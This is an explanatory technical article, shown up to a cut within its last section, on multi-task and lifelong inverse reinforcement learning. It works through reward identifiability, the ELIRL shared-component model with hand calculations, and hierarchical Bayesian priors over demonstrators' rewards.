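# Transferring Shared Reward Components Across Tasks and Demonstrators

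## Learning many rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person or other agent wants from what they do. It represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions. The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour supplies the evidence. Much of the field infers one reward from one set of demonstrations. Multi-task IRL infers several rewards at once and aims to use evidence about each to help infer the others. The rewards may belong to several tasks that one person teaches, or to several people who want different things in the same surroundings.

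*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2022) describes a household robot whose owner first demonstrates how to load the dishwasher and later how to set the dining table. Both tasks involve plates and cutlery, and in both the robot should avoid breaking wine glasses. If the robot learned the second task from scratch, the owner would have to demonstrate much of this again. A housemate with different preferences about the kitchen would be a second demonstrator, and the robot would have another reward to learn.

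### Decisions, rewards and demonstrations

IRL usually describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (where the plates are, where the robot stands), a set of actions (grasp, carry, put down), and probabilities T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process also includes the reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there onwards.

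Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest value. IRL does the reverse. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as finding the reward that best explains an observed policy or a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). Learning the reward helps when the environment changes. If the owner moves the dishwasher, copied movements are useless, but the robot can still plan towards the same reward in the new kitchen.

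Many methods assume a linear reward,

r(x) = θ·x,

where x lists the measurable features of a state (plates put away, glasses broken, noise) and θ holds one weight for each. Adding up the features along a trajectory ζ gives a total f(ζ), and the trajectory's reward is θ·f(ζ). Real demonstrators are inconsistent, so the learner also needs a model of imperfect choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the one that most later work builds on:

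P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. Among all distributions that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, which is to say that it adds no further preferences. The learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. In practice it compares feature totals. If the owner breaks fewer glasses than the model predicts, the weight on breakages falls until the two agree.

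The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that ends half the time in a loss of 100. The simple formula can predict that the demonstrator takes the shortcut, because it treats the lucky outcome as something the demonstrator can choose. The causal version avoids this error by modelling one action at a time. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and that value includes a small bonus for randomising.

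Sometimes the data are choices between pairs. The robot lays the table in two ways and the owner points to the better one. The usual model here is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each item i a strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the step to rewards: write each strength as the exponential of a reward, and the probability becomes

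P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is what the maximum-entropy formula gives when there are only two trajectories to choose from, and it is again fitted by maximum likelihood. The linear form is used here too. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall wrote strengths as linear combinations of features as early as 1973. Comparisons let the learner ask about situations that no demonstration covers, but Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons demand more mental effort from the user.

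Both formulas are assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true relationship is very complex, so an error in the behavioural model can cause errors in the inferred reward even when data is plentiful.

### Why one person's behaviour fits many rewards

Suppose a plate is either in the sink or in the dishwasher, and at each step the owner moves it to the other place or leaves it. The discount factor is 0.5. The robot has watched long enough to know the owner's habits exactly. The owner loads a plate from the sink with probability 0.9 and leaves a loaded plate where it is with probability 0.9. Here are two rewards that produce this behaviour under the causal model.

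| Situation and action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| In the sink: load it | 0 | 4.4 |
| In the sink: leave it | 0 | 0 |
| In the dishwasher: leave it | 4.4 | 0 |
| In the dishwasher: take it out | 4.4 | −4.4 |

Under A, the owner wants the plate to be in the dishwasher and is indifferent to the work. Under B, the owner likes loading, dislikes unloading and does not care where the plate is. Under A, loading gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 4.4 more, which is an advantage of 2.2 after discounting. Under B, loading gives an immediate reward of 4.4 but leads to a state worth 4.4 less, because the pleasure of loading is over, so the net advantage after discounting is also 2.2. In both cases the odds in favour of loading are e²·², or about 9 to 1. The same calculation applies to a plate already in the dishwasher.

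Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general result. Choose any value function v at all, and exactly one reward both has that value function and produces the observed policy π:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and λ is the weight on the bonus for randomising (1 in the example). A problem with n states therefore leaves n numbers free, even with perfect knowledge of the policy. In the kitchen there are four reward entries, behaviour fixes two of them, and two remain. One is a constant added everywhere, which affects nothing. The other is the difference between A and B. Matters are worse with a demonstrator who always takes the best action, because then a reward of zero everywhere also fits.

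Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. A robot that only has to imitate the owner in the same kitchen can use A or B. Gleave and Toyer say that potential shaping, the technical name for the v terms in the formula, never changes the optimal policy and may be ignored, but this holds only while the discount factor stays the same. If the owner is about to leave the house, so that only the present step counts and γ is 0, reward A predicts indifference between loading the plate and leaving it, while B predicts loading at odds of 81 to 1.

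Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a learner free to design the environments needs a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Both results require the reward to stay the same throughout. Different tasks have different rewards, and sharing reward components between them introduces another ambiguity.

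The analysis so far assumed unlimited observation. If the owner loads a plate from the sink in nine of ten observations, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true probability of loading runs from about 0.56 to above 0.99, so the size of the advantage is almost unknown. And if every demonstration stops once the plate is loaded, the robot has no evidence about what the owner does with a loaded plate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this gap in its identification theorem, under which the data can rule out neither potential shaping nor changes to the reward where the observed policy never goes. Coverage, meaning how fully the demonstrations visit the states and choices that reveal a reward, is hard to improve by changing the kind of demonstrator. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which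 a more random demonstrator visits more states than a decisive one but shows weaker preferences in each.

The resulting errors can be large. Amin and Singh hid one reward of 10 and five rewards of 1 in a grid of 100 cells and gave the learner the agent's complete policy in a single maze. Even with the best choice of maze and settings, the largest error on any cell was above 5.

Methods that learn from a single task have to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts these methods into those that pick a reward arbitrarily, those that guard against the worst case, and those that average over a prior distribution. With data from other tasks or people, a method could base more of that choice on evidence.

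### Separate rewards, one reward, or something between

The simplest approach is to fit a separate reward for each task or person, so that data from one can't distort the reward learned for another. But each fit uses only its own demonstrations, and as Tran and colleagues observe, any gaps in their coverage carry over to the fit. With 50 people and 20 features, the learner must estimate 1,000 weights, and each additional person adds 20. Each person must also provide enough demonstrations to learn their whole reward.

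Complete pooling fits one reward for everybody. In the same example, all the data are used to estimate just 20 weights, so random error is small. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who presumably had similar route preferences. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

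When people disagree, complete pooling causes errors that more data cannot remove. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A system with a single reward can always give the majority's answer, which fails 49 per cent of users, or it can mix the answers in proportion, which fails everyone about half the time. If the reward depended on the user, the system could give everyone the answer they prefer.

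Partial pooling fits separate but related rewards. If three shared components can build all 50 rewards, the learner estimates 60 numbers for the components and 150 for how people combine them, 210 in all, and a new person adds only three. One person's demonstrations can also cover states that another never visits. However, the method assumes that the shared components can express everyone's reward. If someone wants something that no combination of the three can express, more demonstrations will not correct the error.

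The number of people matters as well as the amount of data. Barreto and colleagues considered m people who each make n comparisons, and bounded the gap between a model's error on those comparisons and its error across the whole population. For large m, their bound is roughly

√( 2 ln(2/δ) · (W/n + B) / m ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, W is the average variance of the error within one person's choices, and B is the variance of the average error from person to person. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the W term. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest with a single comparison from each of as many people as possible. This is advice about the population average, however, and one comparison tells the learner very little about the person who made it. The same analysis counts against individual rewards when everyone agrees: the model then has more to learn and nothing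 to gain.

### Transfer between tasks

Forward transfer is improvement on a new task or person due to what the learner already knows. A robot that has learned to load the dishwasher shows forward transfer if it then needs fewer demonstrations to learn to set the table. Backward transfer, which Mendez and colleagues call reverse transfer, is a change on an earlier task due to later learning. For example, setting the table might teach the robot something about handling glasses that improves its loading. Mendez and colleagues measure this as the difference between the error in a task's reward just after the robot learned that task and the error after it has learned all the tasks. Negative transfer is harm that sharing does to either earlier or later tasks. For example, a robot that learned from loading the dishwasher that plates belong out of sight will set the table badly.

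Methods for partial pooling differ in what they share. Mendez and colleagues build every reward from a small set of common components. A second approach treats each reward as a draw from a population distribution and learns that distribution from everyone's data. A third gives all task rewards a common part and adds a separate part for each task. Barreto and colleagues learn reward features from many people, then fit only the weights on those features for each new person. These approaches differ in whether behaviour contains enough information to recover the shared structure, and in whether that structure improves later tasks without making earlier ones worse. They also differ in whether what is learned from some people applies to others who contributed no data, and in whether pooling hides an individual's intent where it differs from the group's.

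## Rewards built from a few shared components

Loading the dishwasher, setting the table and clearing up after dinner have different goals, but the owner dislikes broken glasses, spilled water and noise in all three. If the same concerns recur across tasks, a short list of them should be enough to build the reward for every household task, including tasks the robot hasn't seen yet. Such a list is a shared basis, a small set of reward components that combine to give each task's reward. Each component is itself a complete reward function. A task's coefficients are the amounts of each component in its reward. A short demonstration may be enough to determine a new task's coefficients, even if the demonstration misses situations that other tasks have covered.

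People who want opposite things can still share a basis. Kumar and Daumé (2012), in *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning*, proposed such a basis for ordinary prediction problems and considered two tasks with weights w and −w. A method that groups tasks by distance would put them in different groups and share nothing between them, although their weights are multiples of the same vector. In the household, someone who likes the radio on and someone who can't stand it can share a radio component, with a positive coefficient for one and a negative one for the other.

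The assumption that many rewards are combinations of a few components is called low rank, and it is still used. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to the rewards of many tasks or users in ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents explore to find out what the rewards are. Tran and colleagues apply it to the logarithms of policies rather than to rewards.

### An early version that needed every task at once

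In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of a Dictionary of Primitive Tasks*, Mangin and Oudeyer gave the example of a child watching a new ball game. The child can already run, grasp and throw, so they don't need to follow the position of every joint. They only need to recognise the familiar actions and see how the game combines them.

Mangin and Oudeyer (2014), in *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They wrote each task's reward weights as θ = Dh, where the columns of D are primitive rewards and h holds the task's coefficients. The algorithm minimises the squared difference between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those that the reward predicts, giving most weight to the states the demonstrator visits most. It improves the coefficients with D fixed, then D with the coefficients fixed, and repeats until neither changes.

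The test world was a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, so a reward without shared structure had 400 free parameters. Each of 100 tasks had a reward mixed at random from five primitive rewards, and each came with ten demonstrations of ten steps. With enough tasks, the shared model performed better than models fitted separately to each task. It also did better on a new task with only one demonstration, where a separate fit often placed value only around the demonstrator's path. Because the tasks were built from five primitives, the experiment tested whether the algorithm could exploit shared structure and left open whether real tasks have any.

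Mangin and Oudeyer also tried a shortcut, which was to fit each task separately and then use principal component analysis to extract the main directions of variation among the fitted weights. The resulting basis worked poorly. They argue that this is because distance between weights is the wrong measure in IRL, where very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The shortcut was still useful as a starting point for the full algorithm, whose result depended heavily on where the search began. The full algorithm also needed all the tasks at once, whereas a household robot meets them one at a time.

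### The ELIRL model

Mendez and colleagues presented the first lifelong version, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), at NeurIPS in 2018. In the lifelong setting, tasks arrive in sequence. The learner does not know how many tasks will come or in what order, and it may have to perform a task from long ago at any moment.

Each task t has d reward features and a weight vector θₜ. ELIRL assumes that

θₜ = L sₜ,

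where L is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Each column is one reward component. The vector sₜ holds the task's k coefficients.

A prior then expresses which rewards are plausible before the learner sees any behaviour. For N tasks it is proportional to

exp(−Nλ‖L‖²) × Πₜ exp(−μ‖sₜ‖₁).

The first factor is a Gaussian prior on L, which makes large entries improbable; ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second is a Laplace prior on the coefficients, where ‖sₜ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. It favours sparse coefficients, with most exactly zero, so that each task uses only a few components. Both factors are needed. Doubling L and halving every sₜ leaves all the rewards unchanged, so without a penalty on L the learner could avoid the sparsity penalty by making the components larger and the coefficients smaller.

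Combining this prior with the maximum-entropy likelihood, taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the joint objective:

minimise over L: (1/N) Σₜ min over sₜ { −(1/nₜ) Σⱼ log P(ζⱼ | L sₜ) + μ‖sₜ‖₁ } + λ‖L‖²,

where ζⱼ runs over the nₜ demonstrations of task t. The first term inside the braces measures how badly the reward L sₜ explains the demonstrations. Division by nₜ gives every task the same importance, however many demonstrations it has. It also has a less obvious effect. In ordinary Bayesian estimation, the data gradually overwhelm the prior. In ELIRL the fit term is an average, so the sparsity penalty is just as strong after a thousand demonstrations as after ten.

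The saving in parameters can be large. Take 100 tasks, 217 features and 5 components. (Mendez and colleagues used 217 features in a simulated grid world, where each feature records whether the nearest object of some colour lies within some distance.)

| | Separate rewards | Shared basis |
|---|---|---|
| Components | none | 217 × 5 = 1,085 |
| Numbers for the tasks | 100 × 217 = 21,700 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
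| Total | 21,700 | 1,585 |
| Each further task | 217 | 5 |

The shared model has fewer parameters than separate rewards would only when there are six or more tasks, because its components alone take 1,085 parameters.

### Learning one task at a time

The joint objective is convex in L for fixed coefficients and in the coefficients for fixed L, but not in both together. The usual approach is to alternate between optimizing L and the coefficients, as Mangin and Oudeyer did. Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), who presented the lifelong method *ELLA* for prediction tasks, identified two reasons why this requires too much computation as tasks accumulate. Every evaluation of the objective uses the data from all previous tasks, and every candidate L requires new coefficients for all of those tasks. ELIRL adopts their solutions and replaces the prediction loss with the IRL likelihood.

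To avoid returning to old data, ELIRL summarises each task by a quadratic approximation. It first runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the new task alone, which gives a single-task estimate α. The average negative log-likelihood has its minimum at α, so its slope there is zero, and a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only a constant and the curvature:

loss(θ) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − α)ᵀ H (θ − α).

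H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at α. Mendez and colleagues drop the constant, which has no effect, and the ½, which has the same effect as halving both penalties. The objective becomes

minimise over L: (1/N) Σₜ min over sₜ { (αₜ − L sₜ)ᵀ Hₜ (αₜ − L sₜ) + μ‖sₜ‖₁ } + λ‖L‖².

The demonstrations have disappeared. All that remains of each task is αₜ and Hₜ.

In maximum-entropy IRL, H is the covariance of the feature totals across the trajectories that the model predicts under α. If a feature's total varies widely between plausible trajectories, a small change in its weight noticeably changes the predicted behaviour, so H heavily penalises moving that weight away from α. If the total never varies, behaviour provides no evidence about the weight, so H adds no penalty and the shared components can set it freely. This partly answers Mangin and Oudeyer's complaint about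 the shortcut, because ELIRL measures the distance between two sets of weights by its effect on behaviour, at least close to α.

Computing H exactly would require a sum over all trajectories, so ELIRL instead solves for the policy that α implies, samples trajectories from it and takes the covariance of their feature totals. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mendez and colleagues pointed out that this requires known transition probabilities. H also does not depend on how many demonstrations went into α, so an unreliable estimate from two demonstrations influences the components as much as a reliable one from two hundred.

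The complete procedure for a new task has four steps:

1. Fit α to the new demonstrations alone.
2. Estimate H from trajectories sampled under α.
3. Hold L fixed and find the coefficients s that minimise (α − Ls)ᵀH(α − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁. This is the lasso, a standard form of sparse regression.
4. Hold the coefficients of all tasks fixed and find the L that minimises the average of these costs plus λ‖L‖².

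The learned reward for the task is then Ls, and the robot plans with it as with any other reward. Steps 3 and 4 run only once per task. Earlier tasks keep their coefficients, but their rewards still change because they use the new L.

### A coefficient update by hand

Suppose that H is the identity matrix and that L has two orthonormal components, which means that each has length one and they are at right angles. The first rewards putting plates away and the second rewards quiet. The projections of α onto them are 2.0 and 0.3, and the sparsity penalty μ is 1. The cost in step 3 then splits into two separate problems:

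(2.0 − s₁)² + |s₁| and (0.3 − s₂)² + |s₂|.

Setting the derivative −2(2.0 − s₁) + 1 to zero gives s₁ = 1.5. Raising s₂ from zero improves the fit at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 but adds to the penalty at a rate of 1, so s₂ = 0. In general, when H is the identity and the components are orthonormal, the update moves each projection towards zero by μ/2 and sets any with magnitude below μ/2 to zero.

Shrinking 2.0 to 1.5 is fairly harmless, because scaling down a whole reward only makes the predicted behaviour less decisive. Dropping the second component can change which action is best. If the 0.3 came from a few noisy demonstrations, dropping it improves the reward. If the owner has a mild preference for quiet, the robot will ignore it. More demonstrations confirming the 0.3 will not restore the component, because the threshold stays at 0.5 unless μ is reduced.

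The Hessian H determines how much a component can add to a task. Suppose the only component has a weight of 1 on plates put away and −5 on glasses broken, and a new task involves plates but no glasses. The single-task estimate is 2 for plates and 0 for glasses. No trajectory in this task breaks a glass, so that feature has no variance and H gives it no weight. If the variance for plates is 1, the objective to minimize is (2 − s)² + |s|, and again s = 1.5. The task's reward becomes 1.5 for each plate and −7.5 for each broken glass. The robot has learned to avoid breaking glasses in a task without any, which is the kind of transfer needed in the wine-glass example.

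The same mechanism can also make the learned reward worse. Suppose some trajectories in the new task break glasses, but the owner doesn't mind because the glasses are plastic. If H now gives both features equal weight, the cost is (2 − s)² + 25s² + |s|, and the best coefficient is about 0.06. The reward for putting plates away almost vanishes because the only component that includes it also penalizes breakage heavily. Adding a second component for plates alone would solve the problem.

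Another NeurIPS reviewer asked what happens when dropping an object is bad in one task, such as carrying a tray, and good in another, such as throwing rubbish in the bin. Giving the two tasks coefficients with opposite signs can handle this, but it doesn't help when dropping things is both good and bad within one task. Someone clearing up wants to drop rubbish in the bin but not plates on the floor, and no coefficients can express this if the features record only that something fell. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey of lifelong learning, distinguishes aggregation, which combines components side by side, from chaining, in which one component works on the output of another. ELIRL's sum is a form of aggregation, so any interaction between concerns must already be present in the features.

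### Why the cost per task stays constant

Step 4 appears to need a sum over all previous tasks. Ruvolo and Eaton avoid this by exploiting the fact that, with the coefficients fixed, the objective is quadratic in L and has an exact solution. With a single component and every H equal to the identity, the solution is

L = Σₜ sₜαₜ / (Nλ + Σₜ sₜ²).

The component is a weighted combination of the single-task estimates, in which the tasks that use it most have the most influence. When a new task arrives, the learner adds sα to the first sum and s² to the second, without revisiting earlier tasks.

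The general case works the same way, with a matrix and a vector in place of the two sums. For 217 features and 5 components, the matrix has 1,085 rows and 1,085 columns, or nearly 1.2 million entries. This is far more than the 1,585 numbers in the model itself, but it stays the same whether the robot has learned ten tasks or ten thousand. Updating L and the coefficients takes time of order k²d³, which also does not depend on N. The single-task fit usually takes most of the computing time. In the main simulations of Mendez and colleagues, where sharing made the learned rewards more accurate, these fits took 17 or 18 seconds, and ELIRL added between half a second and about three seconds.

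The amount of data the robot stores grows with the number of tasks, even though each task takes a constant amount of computation. The robot keeps five coefficients for every task. ELIRL can also re-fit an old task's coefficients to the current L, but this optional step requires the robot to store α and H for every task it may revisit. With 217 features, each H has more than 47,000 entries.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

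Mendez and colleagues take their guarantee from Ruvolo and Eaton, who proved three results about the components L as the number of tasks T grows. The change in L from one task to the next shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. The average loss with the old, frozen coefficients approaches the average loss with the best coefficients for the current L, so freezing them does not raise the average loss in the limit. L approaches the set of stationary points of the expected loss, where no small change in the components gives a first-order improvement.

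The proofs assume that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that each task has a unique set of best coefficients. The first assumption fails if an owner teaches all the kitchen jobs in spring and all the garden jobs in summer.

A stationary point may also be a bad solution, such as an L in which every entry is zero. When the components are tiny, no coefficient improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty, so all the coefficients are zero, and the penalty on L then shrinks the components further. The learner would end up with a reward of zero for every task and still satisfy the theorem. Ruvolo and Eaton's algorithm guards against this by restarting any component that falls to zero, either at random or from one of the single-task estimates.

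Most importantly, the theorem is about the quadratic approximation. It does not bound the distance between L s and the true reward or establish how many tasks or demonstrations would be enough. Mendez and colleagues observe that the approximation depends on how closely L s can match α, which in turn depends on how well the components capture what the tasks have in common. One NeurIPS reviewer found it unclear what guarantees, if any, remained once the method combined alternating updates, a Taylor expansion and a sampled Hessian.

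The best evidence that the approximation loses little accuracy comes from prediction tasks. On four data sets, Ruvolo and Eaton's method reached at least 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of Kumar and Daumé's batch method, which optimises all tasks together, and ran at least 1,350 times faster. But two of the four were regression problems, where the loss is exactly quadratic and the expansion introduces no error. The likelihood in IRL is not quadratic, so those two results are the least applicable to it.

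A further weakness of the two-stage design is that ELIRL fits every task alone before using the shared components, so they can improve the result of that fit but cannot guide it. The 1,585 numbers in the parameter count are therefore slightly misleading, because step 1 still estimates all 217 weights from the new demonstrations. Two of ELIRL's three authors later criticised this design in methods that learn policies. In *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020) search directly for the best coefficients under the current L. The resulting weights are not a single-task optimum, so the slope of the loss there is not zero and the expansion needs an extra gradient term. With this approach, the learner may also miss a better policy that the existing components cannot express.

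### Different features and continuous states

The basic model requires every task to have the same features. That fails if a second robot has different sensors, or if the rooms in one house have objects that another lacks. Mendez and colleagues extend ELIRL by sorting tasks into groups, where all tasks in a group g have the same features, and adding a translation matrix for each group:

θₜ = Ψ_g L sₜ.

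L now describes components in an abstract common space, and Ψ_g converts them into weights on the features of group g. The learner fits Ψ_g along with L and the coefficients, using a Gaussian prior to keep its entries moderate. In one household the "avoid breakages" component might become a weight on the distance to the nearest glass, and in another a weight on grip force. This conversion must be learnable from behaviour, and it adds many parameters. If the common space has five dimensions and a group has 217 features, Ψ_g contains 1,085 numbers, so the extension makes most sense when each group contains several tasks.

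Continuous states and actions cause difficulty at a different point. Maximum-entropy IRL divides by Z(θ), a sum over all possible trajectories, and a robot arm that moves smoothly has infinitely many. Steps 3 and 4 never refer to trajectories, however. They need only an α and an H, and any IRL method that can supply both will do. Mendez and colleagues use a method by Levine and Koltun that approximates the reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function of the actions:

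log P(ζ) ≈ ½ gᵀ R⁻¹ g + ½ log|−R| − constant,

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the demonstrator's actions and R is the matrix of second derivatives. Near a peak of the reward R is negative definite, so the first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly at the peak and negative if small adjustments would have improved it. The second term is larger for a sharper peak. The demonstration therefore has to be better only than similar alternatives, which suits human demonstrators, who rarely find the best of all possible movements. To complete the extension, Mendez and colleagues derived the second derivatives of this likelihood with respect to θ, which supply H. The method does assume that actions have deterministic outcomes.

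### Choosing the number of components

ELIRL requires the number of components, k, to be set before the first task. Mendez and colleagues write that they chose it "via domain knowledge". One reviewer asked what the value was and how to choose it in an unfamiliar domain, but the published paper gives no further detail. Relying on domain knowledge was reasonable in their grid world, because they had designed it and knew that five colours determined the rewards, but nobody has a comparable list of what determines rewards in a household.

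With too few components, a model can't capture all the variation in people's rewards. If rewards vary independently and equally along five directions, for example, three components can capture at most three-fifths of the variation. Kumar and Daumé point out that with too many components, nothing forces the tasks to share them. In the extreme, each task has its own component, and the model is the same as fitting each task separately. When they raised the number of components, k, from 1, accuracy improved at first and then levelled off, and a stronger sparsity penalty could control any loss from a large k. This suggests choosing k somewhat too high. But a stronger penalty also raises the threshold below which ELIRL drops a concern, so ELIRL loses more weak preferences.

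Ruvolo and Eaton chose k by trying values from 1 to 10 (or to a quarter of the number of tasks, if that was smaller) and measuring accuracy on held-out data. This method requires an existing collection of tasks, which a new robot doesn't have. They left automatic adjustment of k to future work.

The first tasks also shape the basis because Mendez and colleagues, in their experiments, filled the k columns of L with the single-task estimates of the first k tasks. Mendez, Wang and Eaton later objected that learning one early task then cannot help with another, and that several columns may capture the same thing. If the owner's first three tasks are ways of loading the dishwasher, three of the five components describe dishwasher loading. Their alternative starts with an empty basis. It fits each early task with the existing components as far as possible, then adds whatever they fail to explain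 as the next column. The final number of columns is still fixed in advance.

Other methods let the number of components grow. Kumar and Daumé considered removing k and penalising the nuclear norm of L, the sum of its singular values. This tends to favour low rank, but they noted that the result is not always low rank and that the optimisation becomes harder. For neural networks, *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors* (Mehta, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses a prior called the Indian buffet process. Under this prior, each task is likely to reuse existing components but can add new ones, so the total grows much more slowly than the number of tasks. In *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures* (2020), the learner considers one new component per task. It alternates between training steps with and without the component, then checks on validation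 data whether the component is worth keeping.

Within IRL, *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar test to whole strategies. When a new demonstration arrives, the method first tries to reproduce it by mixing the policies it already has. If the mixture comes close enough, the method stores only the mixing weights. Otherwise it trains a new strategy, which it keeps if that strategy matches the demonstration better than the mixture does. In a simulated sequence of 100 demonstrations, the method ended with about eleven strategies on average.

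These methods replace k with a setting that controls how readily the basis grows. Mehta and colleagues set the number of components they expect a task to use, and Chen and colleagues set how closely a mixture must match the demonstration. This setting is easier to choose than k because it does not require predicting every future task. It still determines how unusual a person's behaviour must be before the learner treats it as new.

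## Rewards drawn from a common population

A learner can estimate from data how much people vary instead of fixing such a threshold in advance. If a robot has worked in forty households and every owner disliked noise, some mildly and some intensely, it can start in the forty-first by expecting some dislike of noise, with an estimate of how much this owner might differ from the others.

People's rewards differ, but within limits. Hardly anyone wants broken glasses, while opinions about the radio vary a great deal. Fitting each person separately in effect assumes that any preference is plausible, however strange, while fitting one reward to everybody assumes that people do not differ at all. The behaviour of many people is evidence about how much rewards vary, so it makes sense to estimate the spread of rewards in the population and use it as the starting belief about each person. The learner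 needs some starting belief anyway, because one person's behaviour always fits many rewards.

A starting belief learned in this way is a hierarchical prior. *Compositional amortized inference for large-scale hierarchical Bayesian models* (Arruda, Sherry and colleagues, 2025) describes models that use such priors as the default choice for grouped data.

### The model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to IRL. At the top of their model is a hyperprior η, a probability distribution over possible populations. A population φ is a joint distribution over rewards and policies. For each demonstration m, a reward ρₘ and a policy πₘ come from φ, and the policy produces the recorded behaviour dₘ. The learner sees only the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem gives a joint posterior over the population and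 all the rewards and policies:

P(φ, all ρₘ, all πₘ | all dₘ) ∝ η(φ) × Πₘ φ(ρₘ, πₘ) P(dₘ | πₘ).

If the learner already knew φ, the product would split into a separate problem for each demonstration, and a housemate's behaviour would carry no information about the owner. Because φ is unknown, each demonstration changes the learner's belief about the population, which in turn changes its belief about everyone else.

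The mathematics is the same whether the demonstrations come from one person doing several tasks or from several people. Each draw includes a policy as well as a reward because two people who want the same thing may pursue it with different amounts of care. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose two ways to link the reward to the policy.

### A prior on rewards and temperature

Their multitask reward-policy prior starts from the reward. It assumes a softmax policy, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

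exp(c Q*(s,a)).

Unlike the causal maximum-entropy rule, this rule uses Q*, which assumes optimal actions after a, and an inverse temperature c, which measures how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. If loading a plate is worth 1 more than leaving it, the odds in favour of loading are about 7 to 1 when c = 2 and about 3,000 to 1 when c = 8. Because c is unknown, the model draws each demonstrator's value from a gamma distribution whose parameters are part of the population.

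Doubling all the rewards and halving c leaves behaviour unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw rewards from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them non-negative and forces them to sum to one over the states. Any difference in decisiveness then has to come from c. When the demonstrators are different people, the model therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares more about the outcome from someone who chooses more carefully.

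The simplest algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward and a value of c from that population.
3. Solve the planning problem for each reward, form the softmax policy, and calculate the probability it gives to the demonstrated actions.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all demonstrations to get the candidate's weight.
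5. Repeat K times and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

The estimated reward for a demonstration is the weighted average of the K rewards drawn for it. Steps 1 and 2 ignore the data, which makes the algorithm wasteful. If one random reward in ten suits a given demonstration, only one candidate in 10²⁰ suits all twenty demonstrations, and almost every other candidate ends up with negligible weight. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which makes small changes to the current candidate and tends to keep changes that improve its fit to the data. Each new reward still requires solving another planning problem.

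### A prior on how near to optimal the demonstrator is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the softmax form awkward and hard to justify. Under their alternative, the multitask policy-optimality prior, the learner first infers which policies could have produced the demonstration. In a small problem, this can be as simple as counting how often the demonstrator chose each action in each state. The learner then infers which rewards would make such a policy nearly optimal.

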